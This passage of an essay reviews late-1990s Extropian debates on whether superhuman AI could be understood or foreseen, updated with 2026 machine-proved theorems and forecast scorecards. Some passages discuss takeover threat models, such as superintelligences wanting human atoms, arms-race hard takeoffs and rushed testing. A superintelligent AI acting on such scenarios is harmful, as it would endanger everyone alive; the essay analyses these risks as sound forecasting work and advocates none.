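Sullivan's case rested on a result from the theory of computing. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means that they can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine when given its table. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do this too. Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, argued roughly as follows:

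1. The universe, including any Power in it, works like a computer or a complicated clock, perhaps with some dice inside.
2. A universal machine can carry out every step that any computer can.
3. Many people, at least, can act as universal machines.
4. A person with enough time and memory could therefore work through anything that a Power thinks.
5. So no Power could do anything that "a liberal-minded cosmopolitan could not understand, given time and data".

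Sullivan accepted that Powers might think faster and hold ideas with too many parts for human memory. He compared these advantages to those of a Pentium over an 8086, an Intel chip fifteen years older. A difference in kind would be more like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of another such step above humans.

Sullivan also did not think a Perceptual Transcend would provide one. He recalled a picture of a branching tree growing inside a square that contains all truths, from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds and formal systems. If the tree is human knowledge, a newborn Power might find every existing branch obvious and quickly explore several more layers. It would still be inside the square, and a person with enough time and desire to learn might well be able to follow it along the new branches. Sullivan called his thesis "very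 vague" and added that he might never know if he was wrong, which is a real difficulty because nobody can produce an example of a thought that no human can think.

On 3 December he borrowed another comparison from Hofstadter, who had made up three programming languages called BLoop, FLoop and GLoop. A BLoop programmer must set a limit in advance on how many times the program will repeat a step, so every BLoop program must eventually stop. FLoop has no such rule, so a FLoop program can search the whole numbers for one with a certain property, even if nobody knows how far it will have to look or whether such a number exists. This makes FLoop as powerful as a universal Turing machine. GLoop would be a still more powerful language, but nobody has found one that a real machine could run.

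A mind at the level of BLoop that noticed how much more FLoop could do might expect something more powerful still, but it would be wrong if FLoop was already the top. Sullivan compared Yudkowsky to BLoop, looking up in awe, and himself to FLoop, who did not believe in GLoop. If people were equivalent to FLoop, Powers would be vastly better at inventing but could not comprehend anything that people couldn't. Sullivan conceded that GLoop might exist beyond our imagination. Computer scientists call the belief that it does not exist the Church–Turing thesis, which has a great deal of support but is not a theorem.

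### Whether simulating a mind means understanding it

The argument is weakest at its last step, from working through a thought to understanding it. Yudkowsky attacked that step three times in two years. On 30 November 1996, he asked whether someone who had lost the visual cortex, and with it all memory of seeing, could comprehend a picture by Escher. He answered, "Yes, but only intellectually". He suggested that Powers might casually invent things that a human with unlimited memory could grasp only after billions of lifetimes, and then only with a "distant causal comprehension", much as someone might trace the workings of the visual cortex one neuron at a time. About things that were totally incomprehensible, he said only that it was too early.

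Understanding something "only intellectually" is often enough, though. A person blind from birth can learn that one of Escher's staircases is impossible because every step is higher than the last, yet the climber arrives back at the start. That person misses how the picture looks, which matters a great deal to an art lover but very little to a builder.

In his message of 3 December, Yudkowsky put more weight on how long a simulation would take. Powers would have primitives that a human brain "could only simulate through billions of years of labor", so the theoretical equivalence of all universal machines was practically irrelevant. Sullivan answered on 9 December: "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He wrote that a dog could run for a billion years without achieving human-level thought, and that many Turing machines could never imitate a universal one however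 long they ran. Vinge had used a speeded-up dog to support the opposing side, but by Sullivan's reasoning, if people could simulate Powers at all, the gap between people and Powers was unlike the gap between dogs and people.

By this stage the two men disagreed less than they seemed to. Both thought that a person could carry out a Power's computation in principle, and neither expected anyone to live long enough to finish. A human lifetime is about two and a half billion seconds. Sullivan's point is sound in principle, but it would not help a patient who has to decide this year whether to take a drug. Sullivan admitted something similar in July 1998, when he wrote that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. He compared it to an old 8086 chip trying to crack codes that a much newer chip changed every day.

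Yudkowsky's third attempt was the most technical. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he called Sullivan's theory "flat wrong" as mathematics. He imagined a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ states could produce. A person with unlimited paper might carry out its steps. But the person could never grasp more than tiny pieces of the whole, because the human brain, by his figure, has only 10¹⁴ synapses, or one for every ten thousand states.

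Sullivan had already allowed for this in his first message, where he mentioned ideas "we don't have the memory to hold the parts of". The example also shows only that people could not hold the whole process in their heads, not that they would miss a deep idea that a Power would find in it. If nothing shorter than 10¹⁸ states can describe the process, it is like an enormous telephone directory, full of separate facts that no principle connects. Yudkowsky himself questioned whether a real Singularity would involve anything of the kind.

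His argument about short programs is better. He suggested that a posthuman might write a program so dense that a person could read all of it and still not grasp the important facts about what it does. Ordinary mathematics has a similar example, a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applied repeatedly, starting from 7, the rule reaches 1 after sixteen steps. A child can apply it, yet nobody in the twentieth century proved that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Mathematicians worked through more and more examples without learning why it should.

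In 1998 Sullivan summarized his position as "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". But when a computer emulates Sullivan, any understanding that results belongs to the emulated Sullivan, and the chips have none. If he emulated a superhuman mind with pencil and paper, he would, like the chips, carry out the steps without sharing that mind's understanding.

People can also understand things that they cannot simulate. On 22 July 1998, the physicist Michael Nielsen objected to Sullivan that two machines may compute the same functions but need very different physical resources to do it. His example was a quantum computer with a few hundred qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits. Describing the state of 300 qubits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no supply of paper would be enough. Hanson asked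 whether this was the relevant sense of "incomprehensible" for the claim that people can see nothing beyond the Singularity. Nielsen replied the next day that he did not think so, since physicists already knew a good deal about what quantum computers could do and why. People therefore need a Power to give them an explanation much shorter than the original computation, and the theory of universal machines does not guarantee that one exists.

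### Hanson and the goldfish

Hanson gave a reason for optimism that does not depend on simulation. Vinge had written that posthumans would be to us as we are to goldfish. In the 1998 symposium, Hanson argued that goldfish understand so little about people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. He rejected the idea that every creature is baffled by those well above it in intelligence. The theories of language, logic and computation all draw one sharp line, between general systems that can express almost anything and narrow systems that cannot, and he thought people crossed that line when they acquired language. Animals have impressive skills but little ability to abstract from them, while the computers of the time were general but had few useful skills. How well one mind can understand another would then depend mainly on whether the first can think abstractly at all and how much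 it knows about minds.

Hal Finney also questioned the animal comparison. He asked what an insect can successfully predict about people, though his argument is about prediction rather than understanding.

Hanson also pointed out that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. This partly answers Yudkowsky's arithmetic, since ten thousand brains with 10¹⁴ synapses each have 10¹⁸ between them. Such shared understanding is enough to build an airliner, where one team knows the engines and another the wings. It may be less useful for judging whether a superhuman plan adds up to something people want, if nobody can see more than one part of it.

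People have crossed one threshold, but there could be others. A goldfish could not have conceived of language, and people might be equally unable to conceive of the next step. Hanson granted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to us. As one example, he said that even very stupid computer systems can understand most things that people explain to them in enough detail. But those systems followed instructions, and Hanson, like Sullivan, mistakenly treated the ability to carry out steps as a form of understanding.

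Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still found the milder version of his own claim, that progress would become harder to understand, very credible. His intuition also favoured the strong version, that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years a more "level-headed" view like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him. Sullivan had dismissed as religious faith the idea that Powers would solve the "First Cause", the question of why anything exists. Vinge said he did not expect superhumans to solve it.

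He then described a superhuman creature that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind. Beneath that, a huge society of simpler processes would sort and combine vast amounts of information and pass the results up to the self-aware part. Vinge took the idea of such a society from Marvin Minsky. The creature would seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good "intuition". Vinge saw this as an extension of our own situation, since people also depend on mental processes they are unaware of.

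Such a creature might be pleasant to talk to but hard to learn from. If a doctor asked why it had picked one drug out of a million, it might honestly reply that this one seemed right, because its conscious part would know no more about the reasons than the doctor did. The doctor could confirm by testing that the drug worked, and could come to trust the creature after many successes. But nobody would understand the choice until somebody reconstructed the reasons, which is separate work from making the discovery.

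### Machine proofs in 2026

Mathematicians now have much of this work to do, because AI systems have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. One is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns formulas that take a string of bits and give a value between 0 and 1. Roughly, it states that if the value of a simple enough formula varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that he and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether this was true because, if it is, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

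The company Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model, according to the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), adds that the system took three days to find the proof and then improved it twice. Each version passed a check in Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic. The mathematician Jim Halverson also checked the proof, and the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied its Lean version. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were still studying the new proof and preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

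So far this fits Sullivan's 1996 prediction. People had tried to prove the conjecture since the late 2000s, and in 2019 Aaronson wrote about an attempt that turned out to be wrong. In Yudkowsky's terms, nobody had managed to invent the proof, but specialists could apparently comprehend it, since they were working on a shorter explanation within days of the announcement. They did not have to simulate the model that found it, because they had a written argument to read and had already proved a special case themselves.

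Other proofs have been harder to understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is extremely hard to compute. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far, although some had Lean certificates. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the machine's version "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and complained that much of it was unclear and that it kept mentioning earlier work without explaining its relevance.

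One day is too soon to conclude that people cannot understand a proof, and a referee might make the same complaints as Moshkovitz about a badly written human paper. Her experience does show that even a leading expert can have a correct proof and still have most of the work of understanding it left to do.

Length adds to that work. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it. Lean code spells out many steps that mathematicians leave out, so the underlying argument may be much shorter. But this proof has to be checked by another program,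 whereas a person could check the machine's answer in the factoring example by hand. To know what has been proved, people still have to understand the theorem's statement and make sure the formal version means what they intended.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Riemann put aside the search for a proof of his hypothesis in 1859 because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. An engineer can rely on a theorem without knowing why it is true, but a mathematician usually wants to know why, partly because the reasons may help with the next problem.

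In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well because a person could rarely solve a famous problem without understanding something new. Now a machine can supply the solution first, and people will understand it only if they do further work. This objection does not support Yudkowsky's stronger claim, since people may neglect to study a proof that they are able to understand.

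The cases are most relevant to two of the six claims about an end to human problem-solving. Machines did most of the solving for these theorems, which fits the first claim. The early work on the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is some evidence against the second claim, that people cannot follow the solutions. The proofs do not help forecast how society will change, and whether mathematicians will run out of problems is a separate question.

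These problems are also a favourable test for Sullivan. Mathematicians demand that a proof set out its reasons, and a program can check each step. Nobody has a similar checker for a plan to reform a government or a judgement about how people ought to live. People had also posed all of these problems, so they understood the questions before any machine answered them. Yudkowsky's Powers might ask questions that no person could understand, and no list of solved human problems, however long, would include one of those.

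## Whether anything after the Singularity can be foreseen

Vinge's "opaque wall" was a claim about foresight. People might understand everything that superhuman minds discovered and still have no idea beforehand what kind of world those minds would make, just as most readers of a detective story suspect the wrong person but easily follow the explanation in the last chapter. Vinge explained that science-fiction writers had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans. In a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, he said that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable".

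The argument that nobody can foresee events after the Singularity can be reconstructed from the position of a novelist, who has to think of whatever a character does. A novelist can't work out what a far more intelligent character would do, or what would happen in a world run by such characters. But people can often predict the results of skills they lack. A patient with appendicitis doesn't know what the surgeon will do from one minute to the next, but can be fairly sure that the appendix will be gone by evening, because the patient knows what the surgeon is trying to do and that the surgeon is good at it. The future after the Singularity is unforeseeable only if people know neither of these things about superhuman minds.

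### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Eight of the thirteen comments from Hanson's 1998 symposium reappeared in print when More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, collected the movement's main writings. One was by the novelist Damien Broderick, who reported that Anders Sandberg had found people using the word "Singularity" for three different things:

- *Transcension*: people enhance themselves, or copy their minds into computers, and become something completely different and unknowable.
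- *Inflexion point*: progress, after speeding up for a long time, begins to slow down.
- *Prediction horizon*, or "the Wall": a date after which people can't predict or understand much of what is going on, because the world has become too strange.

An inflexion point is the middle of an S-shaped curve, like the one Sandberg drew for the spread of new technologies. Hardly anyone but the rich had a mobile phone in the 1980s, and Swedes still called it the "yuppie's teddy bear" after that decade. Then ownership rose quickly, and it had to level off once nearly everybody owned a phone. On the simplest such curve, growth is fastest exactly halfway to the ceiling, so someone who knows the ceiling can forecast the second half quite well. But the early part of the curve looks almost the same as growth without a limit, so people living through it may not know there is a ceiling.

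A prediction horizon can arise without superhuman minds. In a chapter of the same book, Sandberg describes Hamacher's model, in which the quantity of a product on sale sets its price and the price then sets the next quantity. The price settles down for some supply and demand curves, but for others it is chaotic, and any error in measuring today's price grows exponentially. If the error doubles every year, a forecaster who knows the price to within 1 per cent could be out by 64 per cent after six years. Measuring ten times more accurately delays this by only about three years and four months. The forecaster may still know the range within which the price will move, which is enough to decide how large a warehouse to build.

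Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous of the three meanings. He complained that many discussions ended with someone announcing that nothing after the Singularity could be predicted, much as a religious discussion might end with "It is the Will of God". He thought this idea also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the Singularity as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyze what would follow the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

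This helplessness differs from the passivity that members of the list had argued about in 1996. The chicken professor thought of retiring because better minds would do his work, whereas a person who believes in the opaque wall may give up merely because no action seems to have a foreseeable effect. Broderick saw that such a belief could be self-fulfilling, because people who put off thinking about the path to the Singularity would lose the chance "to keep our hands on the reins".

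### Bostrom's argument from steering

Nick Bostrom separated a different set of three claims. *Verticality* is the claim that at some point technology will develop extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that people will create superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge appeared to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, people should say that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one that Vinge had described wrongly. He considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other.

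He doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims were true. It implies that people cannot learn about the world after the Singularity, as well as that they know little about it now. His central argument concerns what would follow from believing this:

1. People have a reason to guide the Singularity towards a good outcome only if they can tell, at least roughly, how their present actions would affect the world after it.
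2. If Unpredictability is true, they cannot tell this at all.
3. So if Unpredictability is true, nobody has a reason to guide the Singularity towards a good outcome.

The conclusion is conditional, and a claim can be true even if its consequences are depressing. The argument is strongest against someone who believes in the wall but still recommends one route through it over another. Vinge came close to doing so in 1993. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but worried that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one based on "fang and talon". Whether or not he was right, he was judging how superhuman minds would behave.

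The first premise is true only if "roughly" allows for ignorance of the details. Parents cannot foresee what career their daughter will choose, whom she will marry or what the world will be like when she is fifty. They still have a good reason to teach her to read, because they know that reading helps in nearly all the lives she might lead.

The same distinction applies to the Singularity. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is *p* if the builders of the first superhuman mind test it carefully and *q* if they rush. If a good outcome is better than a bad one by *V*, and the drawbacks of careful testing amount to *c*, then testing is worthwhile whenever (*p* − *q*) × *V* exceeds *c*. Builders can use this rule without describing the good outcome. If the bad outcome were the death of all eight billion people alive, even a difference of one percentage point between *p* and *q* would amount on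 average to 80 million lives.

The rule requires people to know which of *p* and *q* is larger. Because the stake is enormous either way, a wrong guess would do as much harm as a right one would do good. In Vinge's avalanche, nobody can tell which is larger. Bostrom's second premise therefore holds for Unpredictability as he defined it, since a person who can predict nothing cannot compare *p* with *q*. The premise is false if only the details are hidden, which is a weaker and more plausible claim.

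People who knew nothing about the world after the Singularity would still know something about the years before it. They could reasonably try to delay the Singularity if they expected those years to be pleasant, or hurry it if they expected them to be dangerous. David Brin leaned towards the second view in his comment, because he feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading faster than wisdom.

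Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, economics should explain some of their behaviour, though he suspected there would be only one. Because human beings would create these minds, or become them, people should be able to influence their values. A superintelligence would have the power to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew its creators' values could predict a great deal. Bostrom concluded that the future would probably settle into one of a few end states, each set by a dominant value.

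The prediction about space is bold, but it gives people little guidance, since a kind superintelligence and a cruel one might both expand. It also conflicts with what astronomers see. If other civilisations had produced superintelligences long ago, and these always spread at such speeds, some should have arrived by now. Either such minds are very rare, or they do not all expand. Vinge had once suggested that advanced aliens were too strange for us to interact with, but in his reply to Brin he wrote that the self-destruction of intelligent species would explain their absence better.

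The prediction about values is far more useful, because it gives people a reason to care who builds the first superintelligence and what they want from it. Bostrom admitted that it would still leave much unknown. Someone might know that the future will contain as much pleasure as possible without knowing how to arrange matter to produce it, or what such pleasure would feel like. But people could choose between a future full of pleasure and one full of pain without knowing these details.

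### What counts as a prediction

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He held that people can predict something about the future if they have grounds for thinking some possible futures more likely than others. For example, before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

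Nielsen found two kinds of pessimism in talk about the Singularity. The *Incomprehensibility Hypothesis* is that people cannot predict anything beyond the point at which AI dominates every area where human superiority has mattered. Despite its name, it concerns prediction, and Nielsen pointed out that people may understand something they cannot predict. The *Defeatist Hypothesis* is that new technology will make everything possible that the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict. Nielsen replied that physicists were still finding out what the laws allow. Relativity, for example, almost certainly rules out signals faster than light, and other results limit what any computer can do efficiently.

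This is a good answer to the defeatist, but it does not refute Unpredictability in Bostrom's sense, which exempts deductions from physics. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions. He noted that people already found these hard to forecast in their own society.

Unequal probabilities are also little evidence of foresight, because anyone can make them up. A common way to score a forecast is to subtract the stated probability from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Someone who always says 80 per cent averages 0.16 if the events happen four times in five, but 0.34 if they happen only half the time, which is worse than admitting ignorance by saying 50 per cent. Nobody can build up a record of scores for the Singularity, because it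 will happen once at most. Forecasters have to rely on experience of other things, and the dispute was partly over whether any of that experience would still apply.

Yudkowsky thought that almost none of the familiar features of human life would survive the Singularity. He argued that they come largely from evolution, the physics of everyday objects, and the rivalries and alliances that game theory describes. A superintelligence could replace all three, and whatever depended on them would disappear too. He called this the "simplicity barrier" and proposed that any argument about life after the Singularity must make sense to an AI that starts with no human assumptions. "People will always want children" fails this test because the AI would ask why, and the answer is evolution, which a superintelligence could replace.

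The test is useful for finding hidden assumptions, but an argument that fails it may still have a true conclusion. Yudkowsky also made a large exception, as he was inclined to bet that whatever humans could observe of superintelligences would follow a few simple rules. He thought humanity's fate depended mostly on three yes-or-no questions: whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value us, "we're dead". If they valued us but would not force us to change, people could stay as they were until they chose otherwise. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

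By Nielsen's standard, Yudkowsky had predicted nothing here, because he gave no answer a higher probability than its opposite. He had still identified something worth influencing, whether superintelligences would value people, though he did not think builders could settle it. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, at some level of intelligence, a mind would be certain to abandon arbitrary goals in favour of goals it could justify. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values, whatever they were. Much of their disagreement about foresight depends on whether those initial values last. If they do, people can learn something about the later world by studying its builders. Otherwise, people would have to know what an extremely intelligent mind would find justified, which is much harder.

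On 7 September 1998, Hal Finney reposted an argument from that July about the popular comparison between humans facing posthumans and insects facing humans. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, but their instincts contain a working model of the world. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a successful prediction because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better, and have long thrived alongside people. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that their own model of the world could express.

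Finney's examples are mostly insects that did well. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived among the sand dunes of San Francisco, could presumably dodge a hand as well as other butterflies. It died out in the early 1940s after people built houses on the dunes. It could predict by instinct how a person chasing it would behave, but not that people would destroy its habitat without noticing it. Insects also acquired their models over many generations, as those with bad models died. People may not get many attempts at predicting superintelligences. Finney showed that a much simpler mind can predict some things about a more capable one, but not that it can predict what it most needs to know.

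### A horizon that moves

Alexander Chislenko suggested replacing "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. People could cross it in many places, and it would always stay out of reach. He thought that most people had already reached their own Singularity, since they had no useful model of how modern civilisation was changing. As people and machines became more numerous and smarter, they would seem about equally confusing to them. Meanwhile, large research organisations might build better models than any before.

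Sandberg took a similar view two years later. On 13 October 2000, list member Adrian Tymes wrote that most of his friends had stopped trying to predict their own lives, or what technology would be available, even a year or two ahead. Sandberg replied that this amounted to "giving up their own rationality", because an uncertain future is a reason to plan. He thought a Singularity would make things unknowable only to people too far from it. As they came closer, the horizon would recede, though the distances in time would become very short.

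Hanson had compared the limits of foresight to a fog in which vision gradually fades. A driver in fog can travel a long way without seeing the destination, provided the car can stop within the distance the driver can see. Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 23 metres at 30 miles an hour and 96 metres at 70, so a driver who can see 60 metres ahead is safe at the lower speed but not at the higher one. If Chislenko and Sandberg were right, people could steer towards a distant future they could not describe, as long as they saw each danger early enough to respond. However, a few researchers might be the people best able to see the dangers, and everyone else would have to trust them to slow down.

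### Vinge's concession

By mid-September 1998, Vinge had heard most of these objections. He had already told Bostrom that extremely fast progress was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. On 16 September Hanson forwarded Vinge's message *Singularity* (1998) to the list. In it, Vinge repeated the two mild claims from his reply to the commentators: that superhuman intelligence was plausible, and that progress under it would be "qualitatively less understandable". Beyond that, the form of the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted". He liked to speculate about it, though he usually acknowledged first that he had no business doing so.

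Vinge sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", the list's terms for a very fast and a gradual passage to superintelligence. He then placed bets, which he called "really foolish", on four outcomes. By Nielsen's standard, ranking them by likelihood is prediction. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from a network of many small devices. The second was no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Two outcomes tied for third: human beings with amplified intelligence, and a gentle merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism.

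Hanson replied about half an hour after forwarding the message. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote. He had built the discussion around Vinge because he assumed that Vinge had a specific idea and an analysis to support it. Now Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but did not count them as part of the concept and was not willing to defend them.

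Hanson had a point, since "less understandable" has no measure and is hard to prove wrong. Vinge's change to a milder claim still matters, because a world that is harder to understand than ours may be predictable in some respects, so people who accept the claim can have reasons to prefer one path to another. Vinge drew this conclusion himself, writing in his reply to Hanson's comment that if there was a soft takeoff, speculating about superhumans was "a matter of life and death".

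He presumably chose a soft takeoff because people would then have time to use what they had worked out. In a hard takeoff, they must make all their choices before it begins, so only earlier speculation can help them. Vinge gave an example, though he did not draw this lesson from it. He wrote that one of the few really deadly developments would be a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win, and taking ever bigger risks in the final hours. People can make this forecast without knowing what either superintelligence would do, and it gives both governments a reason to avoid the race.

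### The old forecasts in 2026

Vinge had committed himself to dates in 1993 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. A deadline that moves with the calendar can never fail, so Vinge named 2005 and 2030 as the limits. Other people connected with the debate also named dates:

| Source | Date | Position in December 2026 |
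|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More likely than not before 2000 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky's T-shirts, 1998 | 2005, as a target | Missed |
| The "2014 Club" of Singularity fans | 2014 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Depends on the definition |
| Vinge, 1993 | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Chislenko's father, early 1970s | 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | By about 2033 | Open |

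In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book about the Singularity, Vinge mentions the 2014 Club to an audience. The name evidently refers to the year its members expected the Singularity. Chislenko's father, a biologist, had plotted how long complexity took to double, from the formation of galaxies to modern technology, and found that the doubling time reached zero at 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected progress of computers and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

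By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were still unreliable at some things that most people find easy. If such systems count as superhuman, Vinge was arguably right about the date, give or take a few years. But he also expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, and people were still running governments, companies and laboratories. By Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, the event had not happened, and four years remained in the period Vinge predicted.

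Either way, Vinge did much better than a sceptic who expected nothing of the kind before 2100. His success is less impressive than it looks, because a 25-year window is wide and the forecasts that chose early dates have already failed. Vinge and Bostrom also both relied on the growth of computing power, so if both prove right, it will be for much the same reason.

More importantly, all these dates are predictions of when superhuman minds will arrive. Even a perfect record of predicting their arrival would not show that people can foresee what lies beyond Vinge's wall.

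Vinge's forecasts about the approach to the Singularity had mixed results. In 1993 he expected true technological unemployment along the way, but in late 2026 American unemployment was only about 4 per cent. The network of small devices he favoured in 1998 also looks like a poor guess, since companies train the most capable systems in a few enormous data centres. Sandberg did better with a possibility he mentioned only in passing. If computer parts stopped shrinking on schedule in the 2020s, he wrote, engineers might turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel. They did so sooner, around 2005, when single processors stopped getting much faster, and modern AI depends on parallel chips.

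Vinge's best forecast was about how people would build powerful software. In his 1998 reply to Max More, he wrote that progress would probably stall if programmers continued to specify exactly what their systems did. If they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in the terms they use for animals. He expected people to trust such systems with human lives, as they had long trusted dogs. In 2012, a neural network that had learned from examples won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the method soon spread among researchers. Vinge's forecast did not cover life after the Singularity, but anyone who believed it in 1998 had good reason to start working on how to test and train machines whose behaviour nobody had specified in advance.

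## Whether change would be too fast for people to take part

Testing a new kind of machine takes time, and agreeing on what to do about the results usually takes longer. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed to limit the gases thirteen years later, in 1987. If technology had been moving twenty times faster, those thirteen years of industrial change would have taken about eight months, but people would still have needed time to measure the ozone and negotiate limits.

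A slow passage to superintelligence would also let people bargain and learn from mistakes. Anyone whose labour, money or permission the machines still need can ask for something in return. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that bigger jumps in ability from one AI model to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Both bargaining and learning depend on how fast the world changes compared with how fast people can respond.

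### A series that adds up to four years

Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" opened with an argument for a very sudden change. Hanson quoted the passage to the Extropians list on 18 September 1998, almost two years after the essay appeared, so the wording may differ from the 1996 original. Yudkowsky began with the fact that human researchers were doubling the speed of computers every couple of years. He supposed that computers would match human minds around 2035 and then do the research themselves. They take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling also needs two years of thought, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes on the calendar. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

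2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, so computing power would pass every limit before the fourth year was over. Forethought traces the same series to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

The argument assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research. Engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so suppose instead that each doubling needs *c* times as much research as the one before. The researchers are also twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes *c*/2 times as long as the last. If *c* is below 2, the whole series adds up to 4/(2 − *c*) years. Ten doublings make computers about a thousand times faster, and the time they take depends heavily on *c*:

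| *c* | First four doublings, in years | Ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Just under 4 years | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | Growth slows down |

Change could be too fast for people to take part even if computer speed stays finite. Forethought's paper shows that speed could become infinite only if the time for each round of improvement shrank towards zero, which is impossible because factories need time to retool. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. With *c* at 1, the first four doublings take three years and nine months, as before, and after that computers double in speed every three months. Ten doublings then take five years and three months. At one doubling every three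 months, computers would become 256 times faster while a parliament that needs two years to pass a law was passing it.

Hanson thought that history did not fit the argument. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers had not begun to improve three times as quickly. He also did not expect that doubling the number of chip researchers next year would halve the time they needed. Yudkowsky answered the same day that the passage only illustrated positive feedback and wasn't plausible as a forecast, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever. He added that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to make the change faster. He now based his confidence on his own abilities. Given a computer as powerful as a brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he believed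 he could build a transhuman mind within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

### Max More's Surge

Max More had no doubt that machines would one day reach human level. In his comment for the 1998 symposium, he questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would then follow quickly and almost automatically, and that once it existed, everything would change within hours or days, or a few weeks at most.

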